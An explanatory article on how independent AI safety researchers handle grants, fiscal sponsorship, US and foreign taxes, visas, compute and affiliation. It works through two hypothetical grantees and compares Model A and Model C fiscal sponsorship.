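# Administrative support for independent AI safety researchers: fiscal sponsorship, payroll, visas, insurance, compute and affiliation

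## What an employer supplies and an independent researcher must find elsewhere

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is done inside AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits, but some is done by people who work outside these institutions and live on research grants. A charitable fund pays them for some months to work on a question they have usually chosen themselves, and they publish their findings in papers or on forums such as LessWrong.

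A salaried researcher's job often comes with a payroll department, a health plan, a work permit and a cloud computing account. A grant covers a person's time but provides none of these. Since 2017, a handful of nonprofits have emerged to supply some of them to researchers who have no institution or whose institutions cannot provide them.

### Who counts as independent

An independent researcher is funded by grants and is not employed by a university, laboratory or company. John Wentworth, who won a first grant for this kind of work in 2019, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that "independent" means self-employment "and everything that goes with it". Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year and spent about a day on each grant application.

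Wentworth also uses "independent" more broadly, for people who set their own research agenda. A self-employed researcher who works through a mentor's list of problems is not independent in this sense. The distinction hardly matters for administration, because researchers file the same tax return whether or not they chose the problem themselves.

An employee of a small nonprofit and an independent researcher may both work alone, from home, on money that runs out in a year. But the employee works for a legal entity that can hold a bank account, sign contracts and run a payroll. The difference is smaller for a researcher who founds a one-person nonprofit, because they also have to do all of its administration.

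An academic on an outside grant has a university to receive the money and pay the salary, but academics tend to lack flexibility. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity, helps university researchers working on threats to human survival by providing things that are difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels, such as equipment, software, food and the hiring of outside experts.

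A fellow on a fixed-term programme temporarily has many of the services an employer provides. MATS, a mentoring programme that starts with a 12-week phase, took 446 fellows in its first four years. In a 2024 MATS survey, one of them praised the chance to work for two months "without having to think about food, logistics or anything like that". After the programme, many strong MATS graduates still struggle to find a safety job because there are so few posts, according to Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research office. Those who carry on with grants become independent researchers.

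Some independent researchers have an employer on paper. Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charitable status of its own, and in some versions the researcher joins the charity's staff. These researchers still count as independent, because the charity employs them as part of administering a grant for their own project, and the job normally lasts only as long as the project's money.

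### How many there are

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the number of independent AI safety researchers for 2025 or 2026. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) originally counted independents in a separate row. After a commenter objected that most people who post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, have jobs elsewhere, the author checked the forum's recent contributors one by one and merged the row into a group named "other". That group held about 80 of some 300 technical researchers and also included academics and programme participants.

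By 2025 the field had roughly 1,100 full-time workers, but that total counts the staff of organisations, so it misses most people who belong to none. MATS paid for a new headcount in spring 2026 and was expected to publish the formal results later that year. The contractor who gathered the data noted in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that contractors are hard to adjust for, citing their own case: "I'm not counted anywhere in the AI Safety ecosystem."

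In the 2024 survey, 29% of the 72 alumni who answered, or about 21 people, said they were "conducting alignment research independently" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The respondents were 46% of the alumni of four early rounds of a single programme. If the other alumni were equally likely to work independently, the total would be about 45, but there is no strong reason to assume they were.

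The number of grants doesn't show how many independent researchers there are either. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that BlueDot Impact, which trains and funds people for AI safety work, had made 1,276 grants by November 1, 2026, nearly all of them that year. The grants total $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. At most 183 could have been worth $50,000 or more, so the great majority were too small to support someone for a year. All this evidence is consistent with a figure in the low hundreds for the whole field, but also with quite different figures.

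### What comes with a job

A university or laboratory supplies the following without anyone having to ask:

- A legal recipient for money. Without one, a researcher cannot take grants from funders that pay only charities or other institutions.
- Payroll. Without it, nobody withholds tax or issues payslips, and the researcher has to work out the tax bill and set the money aside.
- Insurance. Without it, an illness or a lawsuit comes out of the researcher's savings.
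- Permission to work. Without it, a foreign researcher cannot lawfully take up the work in the country where the collaborators are, however large the grant.
- Compute, meaning the processor time, usually rented, on which people train and test AI models. Without it, experiments on larger models either do not happen or go on a personal credit card.
- Affiliation, a recognised tie to an institution that a researcher may state on papers and applications. Without it, a reviewer or official who does not know the researcher has no institution to check with.

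Fox et al. argue that independent researchers also need colleagues, because individuals working alone are less productive and lack people to challenge their ideas. They give no figures for this, and they were seeking support for an office meant to solve the problem. Still, a respondent to the MATS survey volunteered that being an independent researcher is "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and administrative services alone would not change that.

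### Six roles that an employer combines

Supporting a researcher involves six legally separate roles. The grantmaker decides who gets money. The recipient receives the money and accounts for how it is spent. The legal employer pays wages and must provide whatever else employment law requires. The visa sponsor files or supports an application to work in the country. The account holder signs up for compute and access to AI models, and is responsible for the bill and any misuse. The affiliated institution is the one named on the paper. A large AI company can fill all six roles itself. A university usually fills the last five and gets much of its research money from outside.

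Each service for independent researchers fills one or more of these roles, and it helps to check which ones it leaves unfilled. According to Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, a fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and holds the funds, provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. The sponsor is therefore the recipient of the funds and sometimes the legal employer. An employer of record is a company that legally employs a worker in their own country on behalf of an organisation elsewhere, and it need not fill any other role.

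An organization that takes on one of an employer's roles may not take on the others. For example, the first jobs advertised by the Fund for Alignment Research, a nonprofit that supplies technical staff to safety researchers, were not open to people who needed a US visa. The fund could pay foreign researchers as contractors abroad, but it had no way to bring them to Berkeley.

Grantmaking is also harder when no institution receives the money. The Long-Term Future Fund had made grants to individuals and small projects since 2017. Its outgoing head announced its closure in August 2026, in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and listed grants to individuals among those that were legally complex for the charity housing the fund. This complexity was one of several reasons for stepping back, and the replacement fund still pays individuals.

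### Kinds of US charity and fund

The source of the money partly determines which of these roles a researcher has to fill. Much of it comes from the United States, where charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A public charity has broad public support, and most funders can give to it freely. A private foundation gets its money from one or a few donors and faces stricter rules on grants to individuals. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants to other charities. The donor cannot have the money sent directly to a researcher.

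Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, points out in *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* that some grantmakers require their money to go to a public charity, and that setting one up is complex, expensive and slow. This makes it appealing to borrow an existing charity's legal status. Ashgro has an interest in saying so because it sells that service, but few people would found a charity to receive a single year's grant. Ashgro also says that a sponsored project, meaning the person or team whose money the fiscal sponsor administers, can receive money from donor-advised funds without a legal entity of its own. A charity that lends its status and administration to many separate projects is called an umbrella nonprofit. Money that it may spend only on the purpose for which a donor gave it is called restricted.

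Some funders outside this system restrict eligibility further. The data company Mercor announced a $5 million safety research fund in September 2026. Manifund reports that applicants must be in the US or the UK and that the award goes to the researcher's institution. An independent researcher without an institution therefore cannot receive it.

### Two invented researchers

Two hypothetical researchers have each won a $100,000 grant for 12 months of work. Researcher A is a US citizen in California. Researcher B is an Indian citizen in Bangalore who wants to do the work in Berkeley or London. The sum is ordinary. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000 to individuals and other recipients.

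| Role | University employee | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmaker | Outside funder or the university | A charitable fund | The same fund |
| Recipient of the money | The university | A, or a fiscal sponsor | B, or a fiscal sponsor |
| Legal employer | The university | Nobody, or a fiscal sponsor | Nobody, or an employer of record in India |
| Visa sponsor | The university, for foreign staff | No need for one | Nobody yet |
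| Account holder | The university | A | B |
| Institution named on the paper | The university | None | None |

A could start on Monday, but the $100,000 would have to cover tax, health insurance and compute as well as rent, so it is worth a good deal less than a salary of $100,000. B could also start on Monday in Bangalore, but moving would be harder because the grant gives B no right to work in either country.

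### The support organisations since 2017

The first organisations to take on these roles in AI safety did so mainly for academics. BERI has worked with university groups since 2017. It had provided over $6 million of administrative and operational support at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere by about the time of its annual report for 2022. Its work has since widened. By spring 2026, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, it was managing research expenses for 26 groups, helping the large funder Coefficient Giving administer grants, and paying living stipends to some researchers.

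The Fund for Alignment Research followed in 2022. Its founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but lacked the institutional framework to hire them. They described BERI as providing "operations as a service", mostly by hiring people its partners had asked for, and their own fund as providing "a technical team as a service", by recruiting, training and managing its own staff. The founders cited helping independent researchers as part of their reason for starting the fund, but at first it mainly supported four researchers who also led it, three doctoral candidates and a recent PhD graduate.

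Ashgro's starting date is harder to establish. A commenter on *Announcing SparkWell*, another fiscal sponsor's launch notice, describes Ashgro as operating "post-FTX", meaning after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a source of large donations to AI safety. Ashgro takes projects into its own public charity and handles their accounting, grants, expenses and personnel matters. This is much closer to what Researcher A lacks than a service for university laboratories is.

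LISA opened in London in September 2023. It housed small organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as well as several independent researchers on grants. It offered desks, meals and help with immigration, and charged long-term residents according to their circumstances. Fox and colleagues listed fiscal sponsorship and employer-of-record services as "upcoming".

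For years, researchers had to find fiscal sponsors by word of mouth. On April 19, 2026, the directory site AISafety.com added a page for people starting organisations, which includes a category for fiscal sponsors. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, credit the idea to Ryan Kidd of MATS, who kept sending founders the same set of links. A May 2026 version of the page, *Founder Toolkit*, lists seven fiscal sponsors: Ashgro, BERI, SparkWell, Beacon, the Alignment Foundation, the Special Projects programme of the research group Rethink Priorities, and the Players Philanthropy Fund, a generalist sponsor with over 600 projects. It does not list AI Safety Support, an earlier fiscal sponsor that has closed.

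The page is for founders, so a person with one grant and no plan to start anything may not think to look there. The same site's list of funders, *Funding* (2026), includes a better fit for such a person, the AI Alignment Foundation, which offers both grants and fiscal sponsorship and, according to its entry, supports independent researchers among others. It appears to be the same body as the Alignment Foundation in the toolkit.

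## Receiving a research grant as an individual

The simplest way to fund an independent researcher is to pay them directly. No intermediary takes a fee or has a say in the work, but the researcher has to handle taxes and everything else an employer normally would. The direct grant is therefore the baseline for judging any paid service, which has to be worth more to the researcher than it costs.

### From approval to the bank account

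After a fund manager approves a grant, the charity must still do due diligence by checking the applicant's identity and whether it can lawfully make the payment. In June and July 2025, EA Funds stopped this processing while its parent organisation restructured. Grantees approved by June 1 had to finish due diligence by June 10 or wait until at least August for their money. EA Funds later told individuals, in its *Evaluation Process Update*, to expect further delays because the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund were prioritising registered charities.

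The researcher then signs a grant agreement. Manifund, a US charity that pays out grants recommended by donors and by experts it selects, publishes its agreements. One individual signed Manifund's *Grant Agreement* in March 2026 for a software library that helps people study the inner workings of AI models. Its main terms are:

- The researcher may spend the money only on the named project and only for charitable, scientific or similar purposes. Changing the project substantially requires written consent.
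- Manifund can ask for a progress report every six months and a final report. Any money left at the end goes back.
- If progress is unsatisfactory, Manifund can reclaim only what the researcher has not spent. If the researcher misuses the money, it can reclaim all of it.
- The grant is a maximum and not a guaranteed sum. Bank and currency fees come out of it.
- The researcher pays any tax, is not an employee, and covers Manifund's losses from claims arising out of the researcher's conduct.

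The last of these terms is easy to overlook. It requires the researcher to protect the charity from such a claim, which an employer would normally deal with for a salaried researcher.

Before paying, a US charity usually collects a tax form. A US citizen gives a taxpayer number on Form W-9, and a foreign individual certifies foreign status on Form W-8BEN. Manifund (2025) said it could get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a recommendation when necessary. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), which announced a new platform for coordinating funders, promised payment within a month of a recommendation, with longer waits outside the US. Researchers would be wise not to resign from a job because of an approval email alone. One American grantee waited until the first year's grant was final.

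### Which funders may pay a person

US law treats the three main kinds of charitable money differently.

A public charity may pay individuals if the payment serves its charitable purpose. CICF (2026), a community foundation in Indiana, says this gives charities more flexibility "but not a free pass", since they still need selection criteria and safeguards on how people use the money. EA Funds told applicants in 2021 that the public benefit of a grant had to exceed the private benefit to any individual. A grant to write and publish research meets that test more easily than one for general self-improvement.

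The charity also has to document how each grant benefits the public. In working notes, staff at Manifold for Charity, Manifund's legal entity, wrote that they already asked whether each project did so, but "that's not enough. It needs to be documented." They cited a case in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, denied charitable status to an organisation that had kept no records of whether the people it helped were eligible. They considered payments abroad riskier still, and concluded that foreign grantees need to track their spending. Manifund's published *Process for selecting grantees* accordingly includes a review of each grant's legality and public benefit after the researcher signs.

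A private foundation that pays a person for travel, study or similar purposes owes an excise tax on the grant unless the IRS has approved its procedure in advance, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. The foundation applies on Form 8940. It must show that it will obtain reports on recipients' work and that it selects recipients objectively from a group large enough to count as a charitable class, so a donor cannot set up a procedure just to pay one particular researcher.

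The grant must also fit an approved category. One covers study at an educational institution and another covers prizes, but the natural one for an independent researcher is a grant to "achieve a specific objective, produce a report or other similar product". Missouri Southern State University's *Foundation's Educational Grant Procedures Approved* (2026) reproduces an approval that the IRS gave a foundation in December 2025 under the same provision.

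An old IRS ruling matters to people who live on successive grants. A foundation applied for approval of its grant procedure, heard nothing for 45 days, treated the procedure as approved, and started paying people. The IRS then rejected the procedure. The foundation owed no tax on the remaining payments of fixed grants it had already awarded, but it owed tax on any renewals.

Donor-advised funds are the most restricted. Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 4966*, a payment from such a fund "to any natural person" is a taxable distribution, whatever its purpose. The charity that holds the account owes a 20% tax on the payment (EY, 2023), so paying Researcher A $100,000 would cost the charity another $20,000. In practice, charities refuse to make these payments. The Treasury proposed detailed regulations in 2023, and the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* still described them as proposed in May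 2026. The tax on payments to individuals does not depend on those regulations because it is in the statute.

The usual way around these limits is to give the money to a public charity, which then pays the researcher under fiscal sponsorship. Manifund offers donors this service, and its *Why self fund your regranting* says that an independent researcher would otherwise have to arrange a fiscal sponsor alone. However, the charity must make its own decision about whom to fund. The IRS says a private foundation's grant to an organisation escapes the rules on grants to individuals if the foundation has not earmarked it for a named person and the organisation chooses the recipient completely independently. In its notes, Manifund similarly warns about donors who earmark gifts for a foreigner whom the charity has not yet approved.

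### What the main AI safety funders do

Before it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. EA Funds set aside about $2.8 million of the fund's remaining balance for existing applications and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications at any time but had not committed to a response time at launch. EA Funds says it is working on processes to make it easier to give legally awkward grants, including those to individuals.

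Lightcone Commons also accepts individuals. According to Habryka, its staff decide whether an individual's work is charitable and provide fiscal sponsorship if it is. If it is not, the researcher can still get money from funders who don't need their grants to be charitable, and a company attached to the platform writes the contract. The platform charges funders its fees, normally 5%, on top of the grant.

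Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is less clear about funding individuals. Its *Apply for Funding* page offers career development money for graduate study, professional training and self-study. A separate programme, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, is open to individuals but not mainly for direct research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited independent applicants but warned that law or policy might limit its awards.

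Part of the difficulty is that Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants that someone else pays. According to its description of its grantmaking, outside funding partners carry out the formal approval and due diligence. An older Open Philanthropy page named the usual payer as a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which could not lawfully pay A without incurring the tax. Open Philanthropy could also use other entities, so an individual should ask early which one would pay. In an earlier version of the grantmaking description, the estimate for formal approval was around a month, or three to six months or more for especially complicated grants.

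The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which gives the typical grant as £50,000 to £1 million. A $100,000 project would fall within that range, at about £75,000 by the exchange rate OpenAI used. However, OpenAI uses "independent" to mean outside the leading AI companies, and it did not specify whether the fund can pay a person with no institution. For a researcher without one, it would be worth asking the fund before writing a proposal.

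### How the US taxes Researcher A

Funders generally leave taxes to the grantee. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology, sends US recipients no tax form and reports nothing to the IRS, but reminds them that they may still owe tax. Getty's *US Citizen or Legal Permanent Resident Taxes* gives recipients of its arts grants similar advice, and adds that both the IRS and California consider the payments taxable income. *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, also describes the blog's grants as ordinary taxable income for Americans.

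A will almost certainly owe income tax, because the exclusion for scholarships covers only degree candidates and A is not one. It is less clear whether A also owes self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare and replaces the contributions that an employer and employee would split.

Self-employment tax applies to profit from a trade or business, which roughly means regular work done for income. A fellowship that supports someone's own research, without buying services for the funder, can fall outside the tax, but the funder's name for the grant does not settle the matter. Payment under a contract to produce evaluations that the funder will use looks like business income, while a single grant to pursue the researcher's own question looks more like a fellowship. Someone who has lived on such grants for five years and describes the arrangement as self-employment would probably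 struggle to argue that it isn't a business.

If A is self-employed, the tax is 15.3% of 92.35% of net profit, or $14,130 on $100,000 with no expenses. The Social Security portion stops at $184,500 of earnings in 2026, and an additional Medicare tax starts at $200,000 for a single person, so neither threshold affects A. Self-employed people can deduct half of this tax from their taxable income and usually get a further deduction for business income, but a fellow gets neither deduction. The table shows the federal result for 2026 if A is single, has no other income or expenses, and takes the standard deduction.

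| | Self-employed | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Self-employment tax | $14,130 | $0 |
| Deduction for half of that tax | $7,065 | $0 |
| Business income deduction | $15,367 | $0 |
| Standard deduction | $16,100 | $16,100 |
| Taxable income | $61,468 | $83,900 |
| Income tax | $8,235 | $13,170 |
| Total federal tax | $22,365 | $13,170 |

Fellowship treatment saves about $9,200, less than the $14,130 one might first expect. Research costs reduce the saving further. If A spent $20,000 on compute, A could deduct it as a self-employed person, and the total tax would fall to about $16,650. A fellow who could deduct none of it would still owe $13,170, so the saving would be about $3,500. A would also owe California income tax in either case.

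The timing of grant payments can affect a researcher's taxes as much as the grant's classification. Without payroll withholding, a grantee normally has to make estimated tax payments during the year. Grants also arrive less regularly than salaries. One American researcher received 26 months of pay in a single calendar year, and counting it all as that year's income would have pushed much of it into higher tax brackets. The researcher avoided this by using accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period in which a person earns it.

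EA Funds offers grantees little tax guidance. Its page *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?*, written when the charity Effective Ventures (EV) housed the funds, says that EA Funds is not authorised to give tax guidance and accepts no liability for the guides it links to. The page gives the guides' last review dates as August 2019 (UK), January 2021 (US), March 2021 (Canada) and August 2021 (Germany), so by December 2026 even the latest review was more than five years old. The page also names an accounting firm that EV has used in many countries, and lets applicants include the cost of tax advice in their grant budget. For A, a few hundred dollars for an accountant seems well spent, because the classification could change the tax bill by thousands.

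### Other countries

Whether a grant is taxable varies by country. According to EA Funds' general guidance, many countries tax a grant that is the recipient's main income, typically as self-employment income, but don't require recipients to declare a grant that only covers project expenses.

A UK grantee whose agreements used the term "independent contractor" filed as self-employed and paid tax accordingly. In Brazil, a Long-Term Future Fund grantee's regular accountant expected tax to be due, but the grantee hired a tax lawyer and learned that the grant was exempt. Brazilian law exempts research grants that count as donations, provided the results bring the donor no advantage and the money is not payment for services. Another grantee reported that Sweden also exempts such grants, but only if the funder pays in a lump sum rather than monthly.

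These individual accounts are several years old and don't replace current local advice, but they suggest that the wording of a grant agreement can have tax consequences. For example, Manifund's terms require the researcher to give the charity a free licence to publish the work. That is probably harmless for a charity that wants the research made public, but a Brazilian grantee might want to ask a lawyer whether the licence counts as an advantage to the donor.

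### Researcher B and the 30% withholding

The US requires payers to withhold 30% of many kinds of US income paid to foreigners. If this applied to B, $30,000 of the $100,000 would go to the US Treasury before any Indian tax. B uses Form W-8BEN to certify that they are foreign and, if relevant, to claim a lower rate under a tax treaty.

The form confuses people. Kyle, one of a group of travel grantees from Australia and New Zealand, asked about it on the Effective Altruism Forum and got one answer, from a grantee in Ireland with no legal background. That grantee had read the tax treaty between Ireland and the US, chosen the article on independent personal services, and claimed a withholding rate of 0% because the work would not take place in the US.

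The rate was right, but B probably didn't need the treaty to claim it. Under Treasury Regulation section 1.863-1(d), a grant normally has its source where the payer resides, so a US charity's grant would be US income. But scholarships, fellowships and public-interest grants that a foreign person receives for activities outside the US count as foreign income, so the 30% withholding does not apply. Payment for services also has its source where the person does the work. B can therefore certify foreign status on the form, leave the treaty claim blank, and tell the charity in writing that all the work will take place in Bangalore.

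Moving to London would not change this result, although B would then have to deal with UK tax. But if B spent three of the 12 months working in Berkeley and the charity divided the grant by time, $25,000 would be US income and the standard withholding would be $7,500. The rate on fellowship money is 14% for holders of certain student and exchange visas, and a treaty might reduce it further. A longer stay could make B a US resident for tax purposes, and different forms and rules would then apply.

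### Getting the money into India

B's larger problem may be receiving the grant at all. Habryka warns applicants that sending money to India is, in his experience, "approximately impossible", and that Lightcone Commons probably cannot make grants to people there.

The likely obstacle is India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA). The Ministry of Home Affairs' *FCRA FAQs* (2022) states that anyone with "a definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme" needs registration or prior government permission to receive foreign contributions. ICNL, a group that studies nonprofit law, gives the example of an American who sends a friend in India $1,000 to help teach mathematics to slum dwellers. Even that transfer would require registration. If teaching a few people counts as such a programme, a year of AI safety research with published results could well count too,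 though the example does not settle it.

The Indian government denies that the law is a general ban, and its Press Information Bureau (2026) emphasises that eligible associations may take foreign money once they have registration or permission. This does little to help an individual. PRS Legislative Research's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Rules, 2026* (2026), which covers amendments notified in June, summarises the Act as allowing only registered organisations to receive foreign contributions. B should get Indian legal advice before signing anything, even if a US funder is willing to try the transfer.

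ICNL notes that the law does not cover money from an overseas employer, so B might find it easier to receive the same $100,000 as wages. A standard grant agreement does not help B here, because it usually rules out employment, as Manifund's does.

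## How fiscal sponsorship works

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that can accept money a funder cannot or will not pay to an individual. In the most common arrangement, the sponsor also hires the researcher and pays them wages from the grant. The sponsor takes legal responsibility for the work, or at least for the money.

### The definition

Fiscal sponsorship is a contract under which a charity supports someone else's project because the project furthers the charity's own purposes. The charity receives money for the project, keeps legal control of that money, and either runs the project itself or makes grants to the person who does.

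No US statute defines fiscal sponsorship. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), it exists only through IRS guidance, private IRS rulings and practitioners' conventions. The legal test applies to donations in general. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721* (2026) explains that a charity must retain "control and discretion" over donations. If a donor gives a charity $100,000 on condition that it passes the money to Researcher A, the law treats the charity as a mere conduit for a gift from the donor to A, and the donor cannot deduct it. If the charity was free to refuse, and can still stop paying if the work strays from its purpose, the gift is to the charity.

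The standard legal treatment, Gregory Colvin's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (1993), describes "a certain contradiction" in the law for a charity that raises money for a particular project. Federal tax law emphasises the charity's discretion, while state charitable trust law emphasises its commitments to donors. The charity can resolve this by promising donors nothing. Alternatively, and more usefully for a researcher, it can exercise its discretion at the start, by approving the project before anyone raises money for it, and then hold the money in a fund restricted to that project. The charity keeps the right to give the work to other people if the original ones do not perform, so the restriction protects the project's purpose but protects the researcher only as long as they keep to the agreement.

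Congress may soon write its own definition of fiscal sponsorship. On July 22, 2026, a House committee voted 23–15 to advance the Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Smucker-led Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act heads to full House* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in October, when tax lawyers discussed it at the meeting covered in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026). It would require charities to report the sums and activities in each arrangement on their annual tax return, and would impose a 20% tax on money they pass through an improper conduit.

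The charity would leave individuals off the list of parties, but it would have to name the "principal officer" managing the arrangement on its behalf. *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026), from the law firm Adler & Colvin, describes this officer as the individual leading the project. If that is right, a lone researcher's name would go on the return.

### What people confuse it with

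Many people call a fiscal sponsor a "fiscal agent", a term Colvin objects to. An agent takes orders from a principal, so the term implies that the project controls the charity, when tax law requires the charity to control the project. A sponsor that only holds a researcher's money and pays it out on instruction is a conduit, which the control test rules out.

An employer of record runs payroll but, unlike a fiscal sponsor, does not adopt the project or judge whether the work is charitable. So hiring one would not help Researcher A receive money from a donor-advised fund.

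Hired operations support is easy to mistake for fiscal sponsorship because both involve bookkeeping, payroll and tax returns. Colvin included it among his types of fiscal sponsorship, as "technical assistance". The difference is who is in charge. The lawyer Stephanie Petit, who co-wrote the later edition of Colvin's book, says that a fiscal sponsor is "in the driver's seat". In *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship*, she says that a charity that only buys help with its accounts stays in charge itself. Fiscal sponsors can also buy this kind of help. SparkWell, for example, outsourced its bookkeeping to Impact Ops, an operations agency that does not offer fiscal sponsorship. A could hire such an agency too, but would still be a private individual.

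A's remaining option is to found a charity. The IRS's short application form is only for organisations that expect to receive no more than $50,000 a year, so a $100,000 grant would require the long form. Colvin also warns that a charity funded entirely by fewer than five private donors would fail the test of broad public support. It would then be a private foundation, subject to the stricter rules that A was presumably hoping to avoid. Money from a publicly supported charity counts more favourably towards the test, so the result depends on who A's funders are.

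### Model A and Model C side by side

Colvin arranged six models by how much financial independence they leave the project. In Model A, which leaves the least, the project becomes part of the fiscal sponsor and has no legal existence of its own. In Model C, the project is legally separate and the sponsor makes grants to it. The other models matter less to a lone researcher. Some give a project its own charitable status through its tie to a larger charity. *The Models*, a summary from the third edition of the book, replaces one of these with Model L, in which the project is a company wholly owned by the sponsor. The company structure protects the sponsor from the project's debts.

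The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, a US practitioners' group, has written guidelines only for the two most common forms of fiscal sponsorship. It calls Model A "comprehensive" and Model C a "pre-approved grant relationship". Its *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship* recommends Model A particularly for projects with employees and notes that Model C is used mainly in the arts.

| | Model A | Model C |
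|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money | The fiscal sponsor, in a restricted fund | The fiscal sponsor, until it pays a grant to the researcher |
| Who employs the researcher | The fiscal sponsor | Nobody, unless the researcher has a company |
| Who is liable for the project's debts and mistakes | The fiscal sponsor | Almost entirely the researcher |
| Who holds the intellectual property | The fiscal sponsor, unless the contract differs | Usually the researcher, as the contract provides |
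| Who reports to the funder | The fiscal sponsor, relying on the researcher for the substance | The fiscal sponsor, relying on the researcher's reports to it |

The last row slightly simplifies what happens in practice. Under both models, the network expects project leaders to maintain relationships with their donors and report to them directly. But the funder makes the grant to the fiscal sponsor, so the sponsor is accountable to the funder for it.

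One organisation may offer both models. At Superbloom (2026), a San Francisco charity that sponsors technology projects, a researcher who asks for "fiscal sponsorship" could become either an employee or a grantee. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* attributes badly structured arrangements to the shared name and supports a proposal to use the term only for Model A. For now, it is sensible to ask a charity which model it means before asking anything else.

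### Researcher A under Model A

Ashgro offers Model A and looks for AI safety projects that run mainly on grants or donations and are temporary or too small to justify a charity of their own. Its *FAQs* give an independent technical AI safety researcher with a grant as an example of a strong candidate, which describes researcher A exactly. Its contract may differ in places from Social Impact Commons' *‘Model A’ Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2023), which fiscal sponsors adapt to their needs, but the sequence should be similar.

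A first asks the funder whether it will make the grant to Ashgro instead. If it agrees, A applies to Ashgro. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship* recommends that applicants submit a detailed written plan and that the fiscal sponsor assess the leader's ability and integrity, as well as the project's fit with its mission. The sponsor's board approves or ratifies each new project. The charity exercises its discretion through this approval, so it should be a real decision and should come before the money.

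The two sides then sign a contract with a description of the project attached. The contract gives the fiscal sponsor full legal control over the project, its staff and its activities. Under the template, no other charity may hold money for the same project. The template sets a term of 24 months that then renews every year, so A, who has money for 12 months, would want a fixed end date.

Ashgro hires A as the project lead and withholds tax from A's pay like any other employer. It reminds project leads that the charity's tax exemption does not cover their salaries. Because A now earns wages, A no longer has to work out whether the grant is business income or a fellowship. The employer's costs come out of the same $100,000.

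The funder pays Ashgro, which keeps a percentage as a fee and records the rest in a restricted fund. A can check the balance on an online portal. Late payment is a bigger problem for A than for a researcher with savings and no payroll to meet. According to an Ashgro job advertisement, its staff have had to find out why deposits from a set of grants were not arriving and solve the cash-flow problem that the grants' conditions had caused for the project.

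A still decides which experiments to run. Under the template, the project director manages the work day to day, and the fiscal sponsor's staff handle the spending. If A wants to rent $15,000 of compute, the fiscal sponsor signs the contract, provided the fund has enough money. Ashgro's staff advise projects on which expenses are allowed and check claims afterwards. If A buys a workstation, Ashgro owns it.

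Charity law also limits A's political work. Ashgro cannot support candidates for office and can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation, so A could publish a non-partisan analysis of an AI bill but could not spend the whole grant campaigning for it.

Halfway through, A might apply for a second grant. The fiscal sponsor's staff would review the application before it went in under the sponsor's name. Social Impact Commons points out that some funders accept only one application per tax number in each round, so two unrelated projects with the same fiscal sponsor could end up competing for that place. The template's only provision for this is a promise to "work together to arrive at a workable solution".

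Under Colvin's default, the fiscal sponsor owns any copyrights a project creates, just as it owns the workstation. The network says the parties should put ownership in writing and that the work should be available to the public or the charitable sector. This is harmless for most safety research, since A wants people to read the paper and use the code. A would still be wise to have the contract require an open licence for both, so that A can keep using them after leaving.

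At the end of the 12 months, A writes up the results for the final report and the fiscal sponsor supplies the accounts. If $6,000 is left over, A does not keep it. Depending on the grant's terms, the fiscal sponsor may have to return the money, or may consult the funder and use it for something that fits the original purpose.

### What Model C would change

Under Model C, A would apply to the fiscal sponsor for a grant rather than become its employee. The sponsor would evaluate the request, approve it and sign a grant agreement. Funders would then pay the sponsor, which would pay A, and A would send the sponsor periodic reports on spending and progress.

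There are two grants, and Colvin thought people often noticed only one. He recommends that the fiscal sponsor approve the project before anyone approaches a funder. A has already won a grant, so it is too late to follow that order. A's safest course would be to have the fiscal sponsor make its own assessment before the funder pays, and to tell the funder in writing that the fiscal sponsor has the final say.

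Colvin calls Model C a "trap for the unwary" because skipping these controls can have severe consequences. The tax authority can disregard the fiscal sponsor and treat the funder as having paid A directly. An individual donor would then lose the deduction, a private foundation would have to follow its stricter rules after all, the fiscal sponsor could lose its tax-exempt status, and A might lose the money.

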